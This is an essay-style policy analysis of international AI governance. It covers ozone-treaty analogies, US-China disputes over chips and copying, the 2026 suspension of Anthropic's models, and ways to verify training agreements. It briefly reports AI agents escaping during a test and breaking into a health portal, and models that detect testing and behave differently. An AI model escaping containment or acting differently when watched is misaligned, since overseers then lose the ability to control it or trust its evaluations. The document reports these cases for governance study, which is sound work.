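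China and India still refused to join, because the substitutes were expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990, members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. It had $160 million for its first three years, and members agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors could not set the conditions alone. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

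A model with invented numbers shows how the trade limits and the fund support each other. Suppose joining costs a country 6 and its trade in the restricted goods is worth 10. If it stays out, it loses the part of that trade it does with members, so it joins once members account for more than 60 per cent. If a fund pays half the cost of joining, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. Each country that joins also raises the members' share of trade for those still outside, which is why it made sense to pay extra for two very large ones. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade limits much of the credit for the protocol's success.

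### Would the same tools work for AI?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes something similar. States would agree on minimum standards for advanced AI. An international organisation would then certify states whose laws and regulators meet those standards, leaving each state to police its own companies. Members would refuse goods from uncertified states if AI was used to make them, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips.

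The import ban would be the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't see whether the factory used an uncertified model to design it. As AI spreads, companies will use it in designing or making almost every product, so members would have to ban nearly everything or limit the ban to a few sectors, such as software.

Limits on chip exports are more practical, because few companies make advanced chips and every data centre needs them. In the model above, m is then close to 1 as long as the United States takes part, and joining is worthwhile for almost any country that wants a data centre. Without the United States, m is small. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could in theory apply some of the pressure, but it would be acting against its largest ally. The certificate would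 also be suspect if the United States used the same controls to keep its lead over China, since a country like the UAE might reasonably wonder whether it was being tested for safety or for loyalty.

A ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would be far too long for rules on frontier models, because at the pace the UN panel estimates, the tasks that agents can handle would double in size at least 17 times in that period. But the protocol gave the delay only to countries that used few CFCs, and rules on frontier models should copy that kind of condition. A state could have extra time to build a regulator for as long as it hosts less than a set amount of computing power. Kenya could take several years without endangering anyone, while the UAE would have to comply before its campus opened. Every state could immediately name a contact for incident warnings.

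The ozone fund would transfer best to AI, because the costs are modest. If an institute with ten testers costs $2 million a year, a hundred of them would cost $200 million, less than a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues project for one leading training run in 2026. Deciding what else the fund should pay for would be harder. The ozone fund covers the difference in cost between two ways of making a refrigerator, which an engineer can calculate. But governments that want computing power will describe whole data centres as a cost of AI safety, and donors will object.

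Kenya and the UAE have already been subject to certification. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the proposal, assesses how well countries fight money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious gaps. It put the UAE on the list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had tightened its enforcement. It added Kenya at the same meeting. Such lists clearly get governments' attention. But neither country is a member of the task force in its own right, and a similar system for AI would confirm what Cameroon's minister said about rules written without African countries. The ozone fund's committee, which gives developing countries half its seats, is the better model.

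Each of the four would need a different offer to join. A reliable supply of chips would probably be enough for the UAE, and in return members could require its data centres to check who trains large models there. India would also want a reliable supply of chips, along with a role in setting the standards. Brazil is unlikely to accept a certificate that depends on US approval, but might accept one from a UN body.

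Kenya asks for the least and has the least bargaining power, because a country with few data centres can do little damage by staying out. In 1990, too, the extra money was for China and India. Kenya would do better to bargain alongside the 12 other African countries in WAICO. Together they could ask both Beijing and the Network for a paid team of testers who work in those countries' own languages.

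## Which differences between states block agreement?

The biggest obstacle to agreement between the United States and China is the question of who leads in AI. Money or a seat on a committee won't settle that, though either can win over a government that mainly objects to the cost of joining. Governments also disagree about what "safe" means, who may buy advanced chips and how far they can rely on American models. Even if governments reach an agreement, their successors may not keep it.

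### The wish to lead

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, gave the American case against international limits at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that Americans' own representatives would regulate AI for them, and told other governments to do the same for their people. This is a serious argument about accountability, because voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but not an international body. A bad national rule also holds back only one country's laboratories.

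After Xi's visit in September, Trump argued that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported.

If American companies are ahead, Washington has more reason to fear a cap on AI capabilities, and Beijing has more reason to fear a slowdown. Suppose the American lead is 12 months. If both countries agreed never to build anything more capable than today's best American model, Chinese companies would catch up in 12 months. If both agreed instead to work at half speed, Chinese companies would need 24 months to reach that level.

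In September, Beijing rejected a call for AI companies to slow down, made in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned in response against fear-mongering and "vicious competition". Amodei accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to hold back China's AI industry. His essay asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which gave Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to an AP report in Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

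Guo sounded milder the next day in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), where he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the UN to be the main channel for governing it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Gold (2026) finds in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi's position contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

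But China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as no UN body can limit what a Chinese company trains. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reports that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but is still unwilling to accept outside limits on development. The two governments are closer in practice than in their speeches, since neither has accepted an international limit on its own frontier models.

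Governments have made progress only on steps that place no limits on anyone. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States supports international dialogue and already works with American laboratories on testing. Later that week, the American and Chinese governments announced an incident channel. American companies are less hostile to international cooperation than their government. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged such cooperation at the same Council session. These executives can't commit Washington to anything, but they make it harder to present international rules as a foreign attack on American business.

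### Rival meanings of safety

When governments with testing institutes discuss the safety of frontier AI, they usually mean preventing loss of control or mass harm. Chinese officials worry about these risks too, but their idea of safety also includes social stability. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten "political security" and "ideological stability" as well as critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg.

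The best argument for the Chinese view is that a government has to keep public order, and a system that can persuade millions of people may threaten that order as much as malware does. American developers have also worried about persuasion, and OpenAI once listed it among the dangerous capabilities it monitored. But if an agreement's definition of unsafe output included political content, a democratic government could be obliged to treat criticism of the Chinese Communist Party as a safety failure, which no parliament is likely to accept.

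Many developing countries see AI safety and fairness as inseparable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in New Delhi in February that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A government whose schools and hospitals can't afford AI is already losing out, but it may never suffer from a model that escapes human control. It therefore has good reason to distrust an agreement that only imposes restrictions.

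The United States has appealed to the same wish for growth. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in June 2026. He said it reflected the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Washington and many poorer countries can therefore easily agree on texts about economic opportunity.

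### What American and Chinese policy documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries' positions using 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These include laws, official standards, company white papers and the papers developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

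Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line in the original. They marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by talking them through.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; the system is unreliable | Use AI to improve safety; bring companies, experts and the public together |
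| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on ordinary product safety and weak on disclosure and liability, which matter a great deal for an agreement about incidents.

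Even states that test for some of the same risks can differ greatly in what they measure. A Chinese state-linked institute tests whether models give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it classed this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order focused instead on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker can already find on the internet. A model that refuses every question containing a forbidden word, but answers the same question when it is reworded, could pass a content test and still be dangerous.

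The study did not calculate how often the people marking the passages agreed. For the American side, it relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. It also used documents collected in April 2024, long before AI agents broke into a health portal.

Earlier American documents discussed loss of control far more than Chinese ones did. In September 2026 Chinese authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated its classification of risks, and Xi now says that AI must stay under human control. Trump has mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". In public, the Chinese government may now stress loss of control more than the US government does, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still wants to discuss uncontrollable agents with Beijing.

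Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the work among forums. The two governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would deal with the reliability of commercial products. Lawyers and scientists outside government would compare ideas such as registering the largest models. That way, a quarrel over weapons or censorship in one forum need not stop work in the others.

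### Chip controls

The United States relaxed its chip controls on China before tightening them again. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Two months later, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review.

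Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres to train models, and on 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to restrict this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 0.1% of the computing power the United States had a year earlier.

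The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its owner will need American permission. Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't tell them, they must resolve the matter before shipping anything.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closed "dangerous" loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. If Washington won't sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company might train on it, letting the company rent the same chip abroad defeats the purpose. Supporters of the controls who worry about AI risk, including Amodei, add that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself.

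China's government sees the controls as an attempt to keep it behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI and threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Beijing could put pressure on American industry because it had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month.

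The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide incidents. If an agent escapes from a cluster in Thailand, the company that reports it may reveal that it rents more American computing power than the rule allows without a licence. If a Chinese official then passes the warning to Washington, the company could lose its chips.

America's partners have complaints too. The rule requires new licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for certain recipients with American parent companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. A day earlier, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which praises "mutually beneficial access" to technology.

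The dispute has not stopped the talks. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China still promised more cooperation on AI in its readout of the meeting. The US Treasury runs the AI dialogue and also helped write the rule. Chinese negotiators may resent that, but it means they are talking to a department that can bargain over both.

### Accusations of copying

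In early September 2026 the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. The agencies were referring to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. According to Business Standard, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

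Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and a company may freely distil its own large model into a cheaper one, but the accusation is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. A developer can suspect this from a large number of unusual questions without being able to prove who sent them.

For safety work, the suspicion of copying matters more than the money. American officials who believe that Chinese developers are copying Claude and GPT will hesitate to send them test questions or explain how a safeguard works. But if the officials are right, they have more reason to talk, because a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

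Neither the US nor China has visibly changed its position on unauthorised access to AI models. The US administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two governments could at least agree on what counts as unauthorised access, such as using false accounts, without agreeing on who has done it.

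### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the US order that cut European organisations off from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered Fable 5 and applied even to the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

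Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaws minor, though it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that this order lacked a transparent legal process.

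Being a close partner gave no protection. Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. GovConWire reports that the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

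Four months earlier in India, Kratsios had argued for relying on American technology. According to Telegraph India, he said that no country can realistically build everything itself, and that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available. He is probably right about the first point, but customers rented Fable 5 rather than owning it, and they lost access in an evening.

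A partner that depends on American models may also hesitate to criticise Washington in a negotiation, or may spend its money on a domestic substitute instead of on testing. The United States could ease the worry about losing access, without giving up much, by promising to give notice before any cutoff and to exempt allied governments' testers, whom it could vet in advance. It could keep both promises and still block a dangerous release to the public.

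### Changes of government and missing duties

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. That order is no longer in force. If the United States promised to warn other countries about AI incidents, it would now depend largely on what companies choose to report. California's reporting law fills some of the gap, but a state law can't commit the federal government to warn China.

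China has a registration system for AI services that could influence or mobilise the public. Providers must file their algorithms and security assessments with the country's internet regulator, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. These filings give officials a record of products, but they may contain no information about an agent that escapes during training.

Foreign governments must also cope with American rules that change quickly. In November 2026 the Trump administration formally rescinded Biden's January 2025 chip rule, which it had never enforced. It also rescinded a control on exports of model weights that many safety specialists would want in some form.

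Congress may now make American policy more stable but less flexible. On 12 November 2026, Moolenaar and two other committee chairmen asked for four bills on chips and related technology to be added to the annual defence policy law. An administration can suspend a Commerce Department rule as part of a trade deal, as Trump's did in 2025, but only Congress can repeal a law. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Even so, Trump may have less to offer.

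No agreement can remove this obstacle completely, because elections are supposed to change policy. But some American policies do survive a change of president. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that successive administrations have tried to shape international standards, restricted China's access to chips and stayed willing to negotiate with Beijing on a few critical subjects. The American testing institute also outlasted the administration that founded it. A partner that wants an arrangement to last should probably build it around the institute's work rather than a president's order.

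### Conflicts of interest and differences of wording

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether each would remain if officials agreed on every definition and form.

| Dispute | Main type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads in AI | Conflict of interest | One country's gain is the other's loss |
| Chip controls | Conflict of interest | They are meant to hold China back |
| Political content | Conflict of interest | Beijing wants to suppress speech that democracies protect |
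| Copying | Mixed | Copying benefits one side, but both could agree on what counts as unauthorised access |
| Reliance on American models | Mixed | Washington wants the power to cut access, but could promise notice and exemptions |
| How to classify chemical and biological risks | Wording | Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons |
| "Super intelligence" or "AI" | Wording | Both names can cover the same list of incidents |
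| Missing duties to report | Procedure | Each government can pass its own law without waiting for the other |

The two governments understand each other well enough on the first three disputes, so they can only trade concessions or leave these subjects out of the agreement. Technical staff could settle the two differences of wording in a few meetings if their leaders let them.

The chip dispute makes it harder to agree on the missing reporting duties. A Chinese company won't willingly report an accident in a rented data centre if American officials can use the report to take away its chips. Washington could promise to keep incident reports from the officials who enforce export controls, but it would then sometimes have to ignore evidence that a company had broken the November rule. Even agreeing on a reporting form would therefore require a small American concession in the contest over who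 leads.

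## What can rival states safely share, and how could their promises be checked?

Rival governments could safely share quite a lot today, but they can't yet check most promises about how a country trains AI. A blank reporting form is one of the easier things to share because it contains no secrets. Test questions about biological weapons are much more sensitive, and a model's weights are more sensitive still. Checking a promise can also expose secrets, so inspectors need to learn whether a state is complying without learning how its models work.

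### Which safety research would help a rival?

American and Chinese scientists already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They then ask what could go wrong if governments cooperated too, and identify four risks:

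- The research could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made them safer but also more useful.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers study as a possible target.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

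Of the four kinds of research compared, verification and shared protocols look most suitable for rival states to share. Verification research is about confirming a country's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and it rarely teaches anyone how to build a better model. Protocols mostly put into writing what both sides already know.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also be used to train a harmful system. Evaluators of cyber capabilities may have to reveal what they know about cyberattacks. Their tricks for getting the best performance out of a model can also be used to make the model better. One such trick was telling a model to "think step by step", which some developers have since built into their products.

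Even verification research carries some risk. Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself, and a rival that helps design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

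These are expert judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. A government that chose a subject only because it was the safest might achieve very little.

### What should rivals share first?

The same reasoning suggests a rough order for particular items, from least to most sensitive.

| Item | What a rival would gain | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | Almost nothing | Yes |
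| Protocols for running, recording and grading tests | Good testing practice | Yes, without methods for drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Test results | Knowledge of how capable a model is and where its safeguards fail | Sometimes, in summary or after repairs |
| Dangerous test questions | A way to measure its own progress towards a weapon | No; each side should keep its own |
| Model weights | The model itself | No, unless they are already public |

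Definitions are the safest thing for rival states to share, because agreeing on them doesn't require anyone to describe a model. The American and Chinese incident channel still needs an agreed definition of an incident. Testing protocols are nearly as safe to share, since a rival that keeps better logs and checks its automated graders is less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

Test results reveal more than test protocols do, but each result describes one model at one time and loses much of its value to a rival once the developer fixes the weakness it exposed. A good set of dangerous questions stays useful for longer, because a rival can try it on each new model. Model weights are the most sensitive, since nobody can recall a copy.

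The order applies only to dangerous capabilities. Questions that test for bias are harmless to share, but a single result showing how to bypass a widely used model's safeguards can be very dangerous until the developer fixes them.

A leading country sometimes has good reason to give away a safety technique without getting anything in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A method for stopping AI agents from copying themselves could be shared in the same way, if it revealed nothing important about the model it came from.

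### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss which problems AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) resulted from that meeting and covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. The organisers drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from bodies such as UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, then revised their draft over several rounds of comments.

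The group met again in May 2026, this time with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others who work at Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They argue that competitors can share some safety work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. Their examples include certain verification methods, risk thresholds and standards for managing risk. They also want research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets.

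The 2026 text is good evidence that scientists from rival states can agree on a research agenda, but much weaker evidence that their governments will pay for it or share the results. It was written to identify points of broad agreement and left AI policy out of scope, so it contains little about what the participants disagreed on. Its support for sharing is also not fully independent of earlier work. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of "areas of mutual interest", and Bucknall and three of his co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Fazl Barez, worked on the 2026 text.

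### A promise to test large models

Two rival states could promise to run agreed safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations before they release it. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a state would need to run roughly 32,000 of them for 90 days to reach that threshold. The chips, with cooling and other equipment, might draw about 45 megawatts. Inspectors would therefore do better to track chips than data or code, which fit on a few drives.

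Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem according to how a state could cheat. In this example, it could:

- report a smaller training run than the real one;
- report the run honestly, but skip or fake the safety tests;
- train the model at a known site while claiming that the chips were doing something else;
- train it at a secret site.

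A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each of the first three methods but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret site, their chance of catching a cheat would be little better than 10 per cent. Inspections can still deter cheating without being certain to detect it. In the earlier payoff example, a one-in-four chance of discovery could be enough when the penalty was large.

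### Declaring the sites and counting the chips

First, each state declares its large data centres and who owns them. A rival could use this information to target its missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same danger when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors then look for sites missing from the list. Satellites can pick up the heat from a large data centre, and electricity records show where demand is unusually high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from 2025, would also have inspectors check aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because their heavy power use could disguise a data centre. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would find and begin monitoring every cluster equivalent to more than 1,000 H100 chips by day 10. That seems very optimistic,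 since a state could build underground or spread its chips over many small sites.

Counting chips helps states check each other's promises. Few companies make advanced chips, so a register could track each chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the registered chips had disappeared, a check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But sampling the register would not reveal chips that were never on it, such as those a state made secretly or bought before the register existed.

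Some checks can be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. They could, however, try to have another device near the server answer in the chip's place.

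*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also proposes using export controls to try out verification tools for later agreements. This would be practical because the United States already wants to know where its chips go. But China may not trust a tool that Washington developed to enforce those controls. Bucknall and colleagues think states are more likely to trust verification tools they develop together.

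### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know that a site has 32,000 chips still can't tell whether the chips are being used to train an AI model or forecast the weather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports one set of tests in which software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. Even software that is 95 per cent accurate could produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were secret training runs and the software was wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only 9 or 10 would be secret training runs.

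Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose segments at random, run them again and check that they got nearly the same result. As with the chips, checking 60 would probably expose a developer that had falsified 5 per cent of the record. A developer might still fake a record that passed, so inspectors would need further tests.

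This check would require the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets, and neither side would trust the other's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, and the developer's side would control everything that left the building. Ideally, that would be only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

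Inspectors could run the promised safety tests in the same place without showing the developer the questions or seeing the model's weights. UK AISI has already used security features built into some chips to pilot confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

Power meters and other sensors could show whether the chips had done more work than the developer declared. Inspectors could also tap the data passing between chips, but capturing all of it would require new network hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, instead proposes monitoring the connection between the data centre and the outside world. This would take far fewer devices, but they would not directly capture the data passing between the chips inside.

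In principle, chips could give the most precise record by signing a statement of which code and data they had used. But attackers have often broken such security features. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these features. Replacing 4 million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Either Beijing or Washington would also have to trust chips designed by a company from the other country.

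### Protecting whistleblowers and using spies

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI credited 287 of them in its paper on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 in its paper on Gemini. Employees could confidentially read part of what their company had declared, and would notice if it reported 40 days of training instead of 90. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. If everyone has to attend the meetings, a whistleblower doesn't attract attention by going.

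If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With a trusted team of 20, it would be about 18 per cent. The smaller team may become the more realistic case, because AI systems are taking over some of the work and a state could choose its most loyal engineers for the rest. Whistleblowers are also much harder to protect when the government itself ordered the violation, since they may have to keep living under that government.

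Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. This is simple and well tried, but a small group can rehearse its answers. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors would help, but they don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse the technology.

Finally, both governments would keep spying on each other. Intelligence agencies can look for a secret site without the other side's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence to protect a source. Other countries, such as Norway or Kenya, would then have to decide whether to believe an American accusation that they couldn't check.

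### What each method would catch and miss

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six largely independent layers. The layers would apply to the promise to test large models roughly as follows.

| Layer | Would catch | Could miss | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A run larger than the state declared | Hacked chips and older ones without the features | Parts exist, but probably not secure enough |
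| Taps on data between chips | A run that doesn't match its declaration | Encrypted data and secret sites | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated training segments | A large hidden run or a false training record | Small excesses within the margin of error | Several technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers | Any of the four kinds of cheating | A small, loyal team | Could start now |
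| Interviews | Staff whose accounts conflict | Good liars | Could start soon; inspectors in other fields use them |
| National intelligence | Secret sites or orders to fake a test | Well-guarded secrets | Already in use |

Combining layers of verification helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a secret site, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 78 per cent. The gain would be much smaller if all three depended on the same small group of engineers.

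None of the layers would show whether the tests were any good, so a state could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model. Some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded for this reason that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's goals matched its developer's.

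The threshold could also miss some capable models, because a developer could copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped during a test. To guard against that kind of accident, the two states would need a promise about how developers isolate their agents.

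### How long would the missing tools take?

Researchers broadly agree on the tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and finds that many measures recur. Researchers agree less on how soon the tools could be ready.

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but they don't cover a developer that owns its data centre. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain currently have no independent technical way to check the training figures that developers report.

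In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing that states can't verify rules on computing in data centres today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Ansari's timetable is for new chips, while Harack and colleagues would add separate checking devices to existing data centres and build one data centre that both sides had verified. Ansari also took the timetable from earlier work led by Onni Aarne, one of Harack's co-authors.

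A few years is plausible only with an effort on the scale Harack and colleagues describe, and no government has announced one. Baker and colleagues found a possible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they stress that many of the technologies either don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to break them.

Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify now and still hard after five years of work. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions is in this category. Satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target, and neither army is likely to let the other inspect its software.

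An agreement to pause frontier development also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause. Computing power keeps growing during it, so a state that secretly resumed work later in the pause would reach the frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the model, an agreement lasts until month 25.5 if the two sides also do matched safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is convincing because a hidden cluster with twice the computing power does the same training in about half the time.

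### Would nuclear inspection work for AI?

These proposals are largely modelled on the IAEA. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Inspectors use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material between visits, and they check the design of buildings for hidden rooms. The same methods could apply to data centres. Ansari also borrows the agency's standard of security, under which a seal doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as inspectors can always see that someone has broken it.

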